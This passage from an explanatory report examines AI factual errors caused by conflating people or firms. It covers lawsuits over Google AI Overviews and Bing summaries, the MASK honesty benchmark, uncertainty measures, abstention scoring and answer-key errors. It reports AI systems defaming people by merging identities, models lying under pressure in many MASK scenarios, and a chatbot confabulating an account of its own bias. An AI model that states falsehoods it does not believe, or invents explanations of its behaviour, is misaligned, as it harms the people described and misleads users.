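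In Scientist QA, the wrong candidate was more famous, as judged by page views, article length and external links, in 61.3% of the questions. But every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. At low effort, Claude's error rate was 17.4% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34.2% when it was not. For GPT-5.2 at high effort, the rates were 8.2% and 13.5%. Errors were also rarer in all eight settings when at least one candidate was among the most famous 1% of scientists.

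Part of the apparent conflict comes from reading the percentages without a baseline. In one of the Scientist QA settings, the wrong candidate was more famous than the right one in 57% of the errors, which does not show a preference for fame because 61.3% would be expected if fame made no difference. The figures for ChatGPT need a similar baseline, such as how often a randomly chosen wrong director would be more famous than the right one.

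The tasks also differ. A model that hasn't learned where a player was born can still name a city, and large cities come up most often in its training text. In Scientist QA, the model has to use a particular fact to rule out one of two people, and it has probably learned more facts about the famous one. For example, it can rule out a well-known physicist if the description mentions a prize that physicist never won. Fame could therefore make an entity a more likely guess when the model has little information, but easier to rule out when the question provides a reason.

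Scientist QA offers another explanation, that the models followed strong links between a person and a particular award, institution or field rather than fame itself. The paper could not test this because the companies do not publish the training text. The two explanations are compatible, and neither study measured how often the names appeared in the models' training data.

If a question about Erik Sandvall mentions swimming for Norway, a model that knows the coach's career well could therefore rule out the coach. But if merged web pages say that the coach also swam for Norway, that detail no longer rules him out.

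## Reported cases of mistaken identity in deployed AI systems

Several people and companies have gone to court because an AI system attributed somebody else's criminal record or bad reputation to them. Most of the cases concern AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates from web pages and places above the ordinary search results. Outsiders see only the finished text and its links, so they can rarely prove whether an error came from the pages, a misreading of them, the model's weights or the search engine's database of entities. Many of the plaintiffs' claims are still unproven.

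### Two people with similar names

In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after its leaders read a false claim online that he had been convicted of sexual assault and internet luring. According to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), Google's AI-generated summary had blended his biography with that of another man with the same surname, apparently from Newfoundland and Labrador. MacIsaac said he later learned that the material came from online articles about this man (Lethbridge Herald, 2025).

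If so, the articles may well have been right about the man they described, and the software linked them to the wrong person. Google told the newspaper only that its features sometimes "misinterpret web content or miss some context", which is compatible with this explanation but too general to confirm it.

The error also depended on the search terms. After Google removed the AI biography from searches for MacIsaac's name alone, a search for his name and a town connected with the other man still returned a summary that included the false claim that he had been convicted. The town presumably brought up articles about the other man. This is only weak evidence of a reading error, because removing the biography would have hidden the mistake whatever its cause.

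An earlier case involves two men whose first names differ only in the order of two letters. Jeffery Battle is a US Air Force veteran who teaches about aerospace. Jeffrey Leon Battle belonged to the "Portland Seven", a group of US citizens who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft*, the veteran searched for his name on Microsoft's Bing and found a short text that combined the two biographies. He sued Microsoft in July 2023. The complaint alleges that Bing, in its summary of search results, attributed Jeffrey Leon Battle's conviction for seditious conspiracy to the veteran, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Faces Defamation Lawsuit in Maryland* (2023).

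Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* uses the case as an example of true statements that become false when combined. The same error appeared in the tests of mixed biographies, where each statement passed a fact check on its own. The similar spelling probably made the error easier, since a system that took "Jeffery" for a misspelling of "Jeffrey" would have merged the two men. People also miss the difference, as in Akin Gump's note on the lawsuit, which spells both names "Jeffrey".

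The complaint's reference to search results suggests that Bing's model combined pages about the two men. But the published accounts of the case do not rule out that a database behind the search engine had already joined them.

### Two firms joined by an "also known as"

The best-documented case concerns a Munich publishing house that sells its books and magazines through an online shop, Verlagshaus24. Google's autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam", to the shop's name. The AI Overview for that search on 20 January 2026 began with "Yes" and described the firm as known for dubious business practices. It warned of subscription traps and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands.

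The publisher and a subsidiary applied for an injunction. The official German text of the ruling, LG München I (2026), reproduces this overview and another from 26 January. The first describes two other businesses, Medienverlag 24 and SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH, as aliases the publisher used to make itself harder to identify. The second calls Verlagshaus24 "also known as Medienverlag24".

Google's software confused the publishers with other companies and invented a link between them. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026) found that the law firm's warning cited in Google's overviews was about the other companies and never mentioned the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies. The publishers submitted an affidavit denying any connection, and Google produced no evidence of one. According to the court, the claim about unexpected bills for "Premium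 Gold Packages" after telephone calls clearly came from the law firm's article.

In record-linkage terms, this was a false match between two firms with similar names. The software treated the names as aliases, which led to a new accusation that the publisher kept changing its name to avoid identification. The supposed alias also made the error harder to check, because a reader who followed the link would have found an article about a different company after reading in the overview that the two were the same firm.

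The overviews probably mixed real complaints about the publishers with a warning about somebody else. Google submitted customer reviews that accused the publishers of poor service and of not delivering paid subscriptions. The court did not accept anonymous reviews as proof, and found that none described people who had been lured into subscriptions without knowing it.

The autocomplete suggestion may have contributed too, since the search in effect asked whether the firm was a scam.

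On 28 May 2026, the court granted most of the injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. These were interim proceedings, so the publishers only had to make their case credible. Google plans to appeal, and a spokesperson said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" rather than the basic way AI Overviews work (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

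The court did not examine how the software produced the text, but its comparison of the overviews with the linked pages rules out those pages as the source of the false match. If none of them connected the firms, the match must have come from the model, other Google data or a page that the overviews did not cite.

### Why repeating a faulty page may be treated differently

German law normally makes a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation. The Munich court held Google directly liable because it regarded the overviews as Google's own statements. One of its main reasons was that the overviews contained claims found in none of the sources. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the links. The court replied that users had no particular reason to check, because the overviews were complete statements in themselves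 and gave no hint that they might be unreliable.

Four days later, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a case about AI Overviews (52 O 62/26). A perfume company had objected to summaries that recommended cheaper imitations of its brands. The dispute was about trademarks and unfair competition, and no one had confused the company with another. According to *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), by the law firm SKW Schwarz, the court stressed that the summaries reflected the ordinary search results and that a link supported each statement. The firm considers the two rulings compatible. Another firm, Grünecker, sees a clearer disagreement about whether a search engine is responsible for what its AI writes (*AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026).

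Neither court had to decide what happens when an AI Overview accurately repeats a web page that mistakenly combines two firms. If a directory had already listed Verlagshaus24 and Medienverlag24 as one company, the publishers would have lost one of their best arguments, that the link appeared nowhere else. They might still have won, because the Munich court also objected to how the overviews evaluated the material and gave advice.

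### Two people in the same story

James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google in Chicago over AI Overviews about him. Apple TV dramatised his story in the series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises his allegations, which he has yet to prove. In May 2025, Google allegedly stated that he was serving a life sentence without parole "according to Wikipedia", and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. According to the complaint, the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. In June 2026, an overview allegedly described him as still serving a life sentence, in Butner, North Carolina.

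The life sentence and the location fit Larry Hall, the other main character in *Black Bird*, a suspected serial killer whom Keene befriended in prison to get a confession. If the system confused the two men, as these details suggest, similar names were not the cause. Keene and Hall appear together in many of the same texts, where a sentence such as "he is serving a life sentence" is easy to attach to the wrong man. Software that compares names or distinguishes namesakes would not catch or prevent such a mistake.

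Other alleged statements are less clearly cases of mistaken identity. According to the complaint, overviews in 2026 called Keene a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". The complaint says he never sold guns, never faced gun charges and was never a kingpin. These descriptions could be exaggerations of Keene's own history rather than facts about someone else.

In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of the case to proceed. Google had argued that its overviews were starting points for research, not statements of fact, and pointed to a disclaimer that AI "may include mistakes". The parties disputed whether the disclaimer had appeared, so the judge did not dismiss the case on that ground. Keene is a limited public figure, so he must prove actual malice, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. He filed an amended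 complaint on 14 October, alleging that false statements had continued until late September.

The cause is unknown. The software may have misread a page about Hall, or the model may have learned to associate Keene with a life sentence. The same claim allegedly reappeared more than a year later, by which time Google had probably changed its models. This suggests the error came from pages the search engine kept retrieving, but a new model trained on similar text could have made the same mistake.

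### Accusations that seem to belong to nobody

AI systems can also make false claims about a person without confusing them with someone else. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over statements from several of its AI systems. According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, these included claims that he had been convicted of assault and had shot a man in the leg during a dispute over a parking space in Nashville. Starbuck also alleges that the systems invented news articles to support such claims and attributed the articles to real journalists.

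The published allegations don't suggest that another Robby Starbuck did these things. If the articles never existed, the software cannot have misread them, so the most likely explanation is confabulation from the weights. A Google spokesperson called most of the claims hallucinations by Bard, an earlier chatbot, and said the company had addressed the problem in 2023. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

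Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its AI. According to Claims Journal (2026), his source is Google's chatbot Gemini, which allegedly told him that it had a "specific and dangerous tendency" to make up information about him. This answer is poor evidence of what caused the false claims, because a model has no record of how it produced an earlier answer and can confabulate an explanation too.

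### What happened after people complained

MacIsaac learned of the false convictions only because the First Nation told him why it had cancelled the concert. He suspects that other organisers may have dropped him without saying why. He also fears that a victim of sexual assault might confront him, or that US border officials might look him up and refuse him entry. The First Nation apologised and invited him back. He has since sued Google for $1.5 million, as The Daily Beast's *Fiddler Sues Google After A.I. Wrongly Calls Him a Sex Offender* reports.

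Complaining to Google did not always stop the false statements. The Munich publishers sent a lawyer's letter on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the publishers to an online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Keene says he complained twice in May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error". If his dates are correct, the claim about a life sentence reappeared about a year after his first complaint.

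Correcting a web page changes one text, but a search engine writes overviews afresh and can give different ones for different searches. In the Munich publishers' case, the output did improve, with later overviews warning readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in a similar context. The court still granted the injunction because the earlier statements might reappear and Google had not signed a binding promise to prevent this.

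Even an accurate correction can keep two identities connected. According to Unpublished's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup*, AI Overviews about MacIsaac now mention the removed errors. A search for the other man's offences returns a warning that they have been wrongly linked to the fiddler. News reports about the lawsuit also put MacIsaac's name next to the crimes. If those reports end up in training text, a later model has to learn that the connection was false, not just that the name and the crimes occur together.

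### Why lawsuits rarely involve faulty records

In *Murray v. Alphabet*, a man from Utah alleges that an AI Overview falsely accused him of sex crimes. He says the accusations appeared only in the overview. Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* points out that, as is usual in such lawsuits, he does not accuse Google of repeating false claims from the web.

This pattern makes court cases a poor guide to how often faulty records cause errors. Someone whom a people-search directory already lists with a false conviction can sue the directory, and would find it harder to argue that Google's AI made up the claim. Lawsuits therefore tend to involve errors that arose inside the AI system. None of the cases described here has been traced to a conflated database record, but that would probably be true even if such records often caused AI errors.

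Lawsuits also overrepresent serious accusations. A swimmer whose birth year is misstated by an AI system has little reason to hire a lawyer and may never learn of the error. None of these cases involves a system giving a living person a namesake's date of death, although the test of mixed biographies produced a similar error. To estimate how often such errors occur, researchers would need a random sample of AI Overviews about people and firms, including those that nobody complained about.

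The pending cases could still provide better evidence about causes. If Keene's lawsuit reaches discovery, Google may have to disclose which pages its software retrieved for the disputed searches. A page that attributed Hall's sentence to Keene would point to a faulty source. If every page distinguished the two men, the error must have arisen in Google's system.

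## Consequences for honesty and for calibrated factual claims

A false statement is normally a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, so someone who repeats a misprint from an encyclopedia is wrong but not lying. Robby Starbuck's lawsuit calls Google's false statements about him "lies", though they may not fit that definition. A language model's answer is *accurate* if it matches the facts and *honest* if it matches what the model's own information supports.

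### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) uses 1,500 test scenarios to measure honesty and accuracy separately. Each scenario concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and includes a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The researchers also ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. The model lies if its statement under pressure differs from its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth. If its neutral answers conflict, the researchers treat it as having no belief, so its statement under pressure cannot count as a lie.

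Suppose a sponsor asks for a press release about the swimmer Erik Sandvall, who was born in Bergen, and hints at the birthplace it would prefer. There are four possible results:

| Answer to a neutral question | Birthplace in the press release | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen | Bergen | Yes | Yes |
| Bergen | Malmö | Yes | No |
| Malmö | Malmö | No | Yes |
| Malmö | Bergen | No | No, although the press release is true |

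In early 2025, the ten models that Ren and colleagues list lied in between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of scenarios. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Newer models may well behave differently, but the result shows that a model can become more knowledgeable without becoming more honest.

### Is it dishonest to repeat a conflated record?

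By this definition, a model that learned from merged web pages that the swimmer was born in Malmö is honest when it says so, because its answer reports what its training text supports. Training it to be more honest would only make it repeat Malmö more consistently, so calling the error dishonest would lead developers to the wrong fix. It would also blur the distinction that the test was designed to draw. Ren and colleagues complain that developers already present gains in factual accuracy as gains in honesty.

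The case for calling it dishonest is that a flat answer such as "Erik Sandvall was born in Malmö" implies there is no doubt about which Erik Sandvall is meant. A librarian who knew of two men with that name and answered about one without mentioning the other would mislead the reader, even if the birthplace was right. Ren and colleagues deliberately left this kind of failure out of their test, which counts explicit falsehoods but not withheld information. A model could therefore get a perfect score without ever mentioning a namesake.

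Which view is right depends largely on whether the model has any uncertainty to report. Kim and colleagues found some evidence that models often do. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia and other factual questions, with many rewordings of each. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors persisted through every rewording and setting without any sign of doubt. With an added instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, that share fell to 4%, and the share of errors for which the model expressed doubt at least once rose from 2% to 32%.

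Later experiments on scoring rules found that inviting a model to abstain can make it abstain more, whether or not it is likely to be wrong. Some of the new doubt may therefore be a reaction to the wording, rather than doubt the models already had but left out.

The answer arguably differs from case to case. If the training text contained only the merged record, the model has no doubt to express, and "Malmö" is an honest mistake. If the model gives Bergen in a quarter of its samples but the system always displays the most likely answer, the product conceals real doubt. However, a model may be unable to report its own probabilities, and arguably nobody is dishonest about a doubt they can't access. In that case the developers are responsible, since they can measure the doubt and decide whether to show it.

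### How to measure a model's uncertainty

The most direct measure is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Suppose "Malmö" takes two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The probability of the whole word is their product, 0.54. Researchers often use the geometric mean instead, here 0.73, so that long answers don't score lower just because they contain more tokens.

In another method, called *P(True)*, developers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct and record the probability the model assigns to "true". They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes how to use such scores to decide whether to answer or abstain. Developers test every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 on questions with known answers, then keep the one that best avoids both wrong answers and needless abstentions.

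Stated confidence is easy to obtain but often uninformative. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* found that stated confidence did not reliably separate right choices from wrong ones in the test where models chose between two similar scientists. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning stated almost the same average confidence for right and wrong choices.

The remaining measures compare several answers to the same question. Simple agreement counts how often the answers match, while semantic entropy first groups them by meaning. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) explains that without this grouping, different wordings of one correct answer would look like uncertainty. It also notes that high semantic entropy does not show what caused the uncertainty.

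Calibration requires confidence to match the share of correct answers, however confidence is measured. *Expected calibration error* sorts answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. If a model gives 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.95, and 67 are right, the error is 0.28.

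### Why agreement misses a stable false belief

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers by whether they vary between samples and whether their tokens have high probability. The table shows which methods should detect each kind. A "judge" is another language model that checks the answer.

| | Answer varies between samples | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift: agreement or a judge | Entrenched: only an independent judge |
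| Low token probability | Confabulation: any method | Knotted: token probability or a judge |

Farquhar and colleagues define confabulations as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which would cover both kinds of varying error. A false belief learned from a widely copied record belongs in the entrenched group. The model gives consistent answers and assigns their tokens high probability, just as it does for a well-known truth.

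Tan and colleagues used AUROC to measure how much worse each detection method becomes. AUROC is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The ranges below cover four models and two sets of questions.

| Detection method | Errors that vary | Errors that stay the same |
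|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe of the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The poor result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the researchers' choice of errors on which all samples agreed. Scores fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary more than these errors do. The weaker results for the other methods are more informative, because the definition of a consistent error doesn't require its tokens to be probable.

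The probes are small classifiers that the researchers trained to recognise errors from a model's internal activity. Adding a second model helps because models tend to differ in the errors they make consistently. It would probably help less with a conflated record that appears on many websites, because both models may have learned it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found hints of such overlap on difficult science questions, where GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong option with high confidence. However, the sample included only 12 such cases, and the effect was not statistically significant.

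### Confidence that comes from later training

Confident errors can have causes other than faulty sources. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their chat versions on about 22,000 factual questions. Each base model gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The chat versions gave 10 to 35 times as many. For Qwen3-8B, the count rose from 50 to 1,768.

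The chat format caused only part of the increase. Chat models given the same plain prompts as the base models still made roughly 4 to 14 times as many confident errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers for each confident error, 68.4% of the errors recurred identically in all ten. Semantic entropy distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well in base models (AUROC 0.78) but barely better than chance in chat models (0.51).

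This is a reason to test the base model too when tracing a conflated record. If the record has hundreds of copies and few competing records, the base model should already make the error confidently. If the base model spreads its probability over many cities and only the chat version confidently answers Malmö, the confidence probably came from later training.

The low counts in base models also suggest that overwhelming textual support for a wrong answer is rare on these questions, at under 0.5%. But they cannot rule out copied errors, because the researchers graded answers against names from Wikidata. If Wikidata and the web contain the same mistake, an answer that repeats it counts as correct.

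A model may have the correct fact even when it makes a confident error. *HACK* (2025) examined errors on questions where the models had the necessary knowledge, and found that 9 to 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure.

### Doubt about the entity and doubt about the fact

A factual answer about a person can be wrong because it concerns somebody else, or because it misstates something about the right person. If the namesakes have different answers,

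P(correct) = P(right entity) × P(right fact | right entity)

Suppose a user asks where Erik Sandvall was born, and the context makes it 70% likely that the user means the coach. If the model has a 95% chance of giving the coach's birthplace correctly, its answer has about a 67% chance (0.7 × 0.95) of being right. Yet it may state 95% confidence, which leaves out the 30% chance that the user means a different Erik Sandvall.

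A model's uncertainty about which person is meant can disappear as it writes. If it answers with a city alone, its probabilities cover the birthplaces of both men named Erik Sandvall. Once it has written "Erik Sandvall, the football coach, was born in", the next word depends only on the coach, and 0.95 may be a good estimate for the rest of the sentence. That estimate leaves out the risk that the model chose the wrong man when it wrote "the football coach". Asking for a confidence level afterwards may not recover this uncertainty, since the text now specifies the coach.

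More knowledge about the coach would hardly help. Raising the second factor from 0.95 to 0.99 brings the total only to 0.69, whereas finding out which man the user means brings it to 0.95. If both men were born in Malmö, it would not matter which one the user meant, so asking is worthwhile only when the answer differs between the candidates.

Semantic entropy does not separate doubt about which person is meant from doubt about the facts. If a model has both men's birthplaces right but assigns a 70% probability to one of them being the man in question, the entropy of its answers is 0.61 nats. The entropy is the same if the model identifies the man correctly but assigns 70% to one birthplace and 30% to the other, say Malmö and Bergen. To tell the cases apart, a developer could ask the model several times to describe the person in question, then repeat the factual question with each description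 included.

This calculation fails when the source itself conflates different people. If the question clearly specifies the swimmer, the first factor is 1, and the model may put the second at 0.95 because dozens of merged pages give Malmö, even though that answer is wrong.

### Scoring answers against a confidence target

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores worse than an abstention, and a model that admits uncertainty scores lower than one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues cite results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

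They propose stating a confidence target t in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, although Kalai and colleagues' 2025 preprint misprints it as 2. A model should then answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

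In the Sandvall question, ignoring the doubt about identity leads a model to answer when it would score better by abstaining. If the model's own figure of 0.95 were right, answering would gain 0.80 points on average. Its true chance of being correct is about 0.67, so answering loses 0.34 points on average. At a target of 0.5, where an error loses 1 point, answering would still be worthwhile, with an average gain of 0.33.

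If the model asked which man the user meant and the user told it, the model's next answer would have an expected score of 0.80. A test that allows the model only one reply would give the clarifying question no more credit than "I don't know".

The scoring rule cannot correct a stable false belief. A model that wrongly gives Malmö a probability of 0.97 for the swimmer has an expected score of 0.88 points, so it answers every time and loses 3 points each time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent rule, notes more generally that such a rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that a model can accurately estimate its own chance of success.

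### Do models follow the target?

Kalai and colleagues tried their proposal on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table gives average scores without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy, no rule stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
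| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers ordinary accuracy but raises the score when errors are penalized, so whether it looks like an improvement depends on the scoring rule. All four models abstained more as the stated target rose. But without the safeguard, they all scored below zero at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, worse than a program that never answers, so they were evidently still overconfident.

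Rescoring older results changes them in a similar way. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), GPT-4o ranks second of eight models on SimpleQA accuracy but sixth when each error loses a point. It answered almost every question and got 60.8% of them wrong.

Smaller models seem to respond to the wording of the instructions rather than the target. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a target of 0.75, telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstentions, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. Even when Moon told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be correct, the target barely affected their responses.

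A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has detected its own uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier, failed attempts to train a single model to follow any target. The researchers blamed the failures on noise from training on many targets at once or on the model's limited capacity.

### Errors in the answer key

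All these scores depend on an answer key, and many keys come from Wikidata. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, found faults in Wikidata's statements while building a test. One gave a politician's party as "independent politician", and another listed a fellowship as an award. They instead used YAGO, a database that keeps only the Wikidata statements that satisfy certain logical rules. The rules remove about 28% of the statements, but many of the removed statements may be true but misclassified, like the fellowship. The share of keys that mix up two people is unknown, as is the share of Wikidata items that do.

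Errors in a test's answer key can make a model look worse or better than it is. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and a model answers 80% correctly with an average confidence of 0.80. If the wrong keys are unrelated to the model's errors, about 40 of its right answers will be marked wrong. Its measured accuracy falls to about 76%, so the model appears overconfident even if it is well calibrated.

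Now suppose that the 50 wrong keys come from conflated records that the model has also learned. The model gives the false answer to all 50 and gets 800 of the other 950 right. Its true accuracy is still 80%, but its measured accuracy is 85% because the test counts the 50 shared errors as correct. If the model's average confidence is 0.85, it will seem perfectly calibrated although it is overconfident by five percentage points.

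Errors in the answer key do more damage when a test penalises wrong answers. At a target of 0.75, marking a correct answer wrong lowers the model's score by 4 points, because it loses 3 points instead of earning 1. In the case with unrelated faults, the average score would fall from 0.20 to 0.04. Tests that penalise errors heavily therefore need more accurate answer keys than ordinary accuracy tests do.

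Answer keys can also be incomplete. "Where was Erik Sandvall born?" has two correct answers because two men share the name, but a key built from one man's item will contain only one. More often, the key lists only one name for the right answer. A grader that rejects "PSG" because the key says "Paris Saint-Germain" has missed a match, the same error that creates duplicates in a database.

El Hamdani and colleagues estimated the effect by restricting models' answers to a list of standard names. Llama-3.1-70B's F1 score rose from 32.3% to 46.0% on the YAGO questions, and from 8.7% to 32.0% on a more specialised set. The list contained only suitable kinds of answer, which ruled out some mistakes, so not all of this gain reflects knowledge that ordinary grading missed. Grading by approximate spelling is not a safe alternative. On a question about who owns a Paris Metro station, the wrong answer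 "Paris" was closer to the key's long name for the transport company than the correct "RATP Group" was.

Name variants can make correct answers look like false beliefs. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined 61 cases in which AI agents behaved consistently on hard questions. The grading program marked 52 of them wrong, but about 30% of those answers were correct under another name or wording. A person or a better grader should check that a stable answer is false before anyone counts it as a false belief. In Moon's study, a language-model grader agreed with hand-checked labels on 97.1% of a random sample of replies, compared with 83.8% for a name-matching program.

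### Remedies that researchers have tested

The trials with published numbers mostly concern factual errors in general, not mistaken identity. The last column is therefore an inference about how each remedy would work on a merged record that many sites have copied.

| Remedy | Result | Likely effect on a copied merger |
|---|---|---|
| Five fixes applied while answering, including cautious prompts and self-correction (Huang and colleagues) | Removed at most about 8% of confident errors | Little, since the model's other answers agree |
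| Methods that supply outside knowledge (Kim and colleagues) | Corrected about 20% of persistent errors, while other methods corrected almost none | Helps only if the outside source is independent |
| A limit on confidence during training (Huang and colleagues) | Up to 35.3% fewer confident errors than standard training | May reveal doubt but does not supply the right fact |

The limit on confidence applies to preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. The standard method can keep widening the gap between the two answers' scores even when the model has little basis for either. Huang and colleagues capped the gap according to how uncertain the model was. Mistral-7B trained this way maintained its performance on general reasoning tests.

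Developers can also use a program outside the model to decide when to abstain. Moon used questions with known answers to adjust P(True) scores, then had a simple program compare the adjusted scores with the target. At a target of 0.5, this clearly beat telling the model that it could abstain. But when Moon adjusted the scores on one set of questions and applied them to another, the method did worse than the instruction at a target of 0.75. So a threshold that works for questions about famous people may not work for questions about minor athletes.

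Checking related facts looks more promising for detecting conflation. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) found that a model's accuracy could fall to 33.8% under misleading context, even on questions it had otherwise answered correctly every time. The researchers therefore measured whether the model also answered related questions coherently, and its answers were much more stable when it did. A similar check might reveal that a model has merged two people named Sandvall. If it says that the swimmer was born in 1968 and won a junior title in 2011, at least one of those answers must be wrong. But the experiments used misleading documents and peer opinions, so nobody has shown that the method detects merged namesakes.

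### Remedies aimed at identity

No published trial seems to have measured how many identity errors a model avoids by asking which entity the user means. The nearest evidence comes from questions that already contained the clarification. When Sedova and colleagues specified what type of thing an ambiguous name referred to, models correctly chose the less preferred meaning about 11 percentage points more often. A user's reply might have a similar effect if the model recognises that the name is shared and asks, but it would not repair a merged record.

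No one has directly tested citing sources separately for each entity, either. A model would attach each claim to a described person, such as "Erik Sandvall (swimmer, born 1994)", and cite only pages about him. D-FActScore already checks facts this way after a model has finished writing. If the Dick Hanley biography had followed this rule, the swimmer's birth and the footballer's death would have appeared under separate headings. A page that wrongly merged both men would still pass the check, so the model or the reader would need a source that did not copy that page, such as a birth register or the athlete's own website.

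Cleaning the training data addresses the cause, but nobody appears to have corrected known conflations in a training set and measured the effect on a model. The earlier arithmetic on removing copies of a merged page suggests that the effect could be large. However, conflations are hard to find. Some of YAGO's rules limit how many values a property can have, but these rules, like a search for people with two birth dates, would miss a conflated item that lists only one value.
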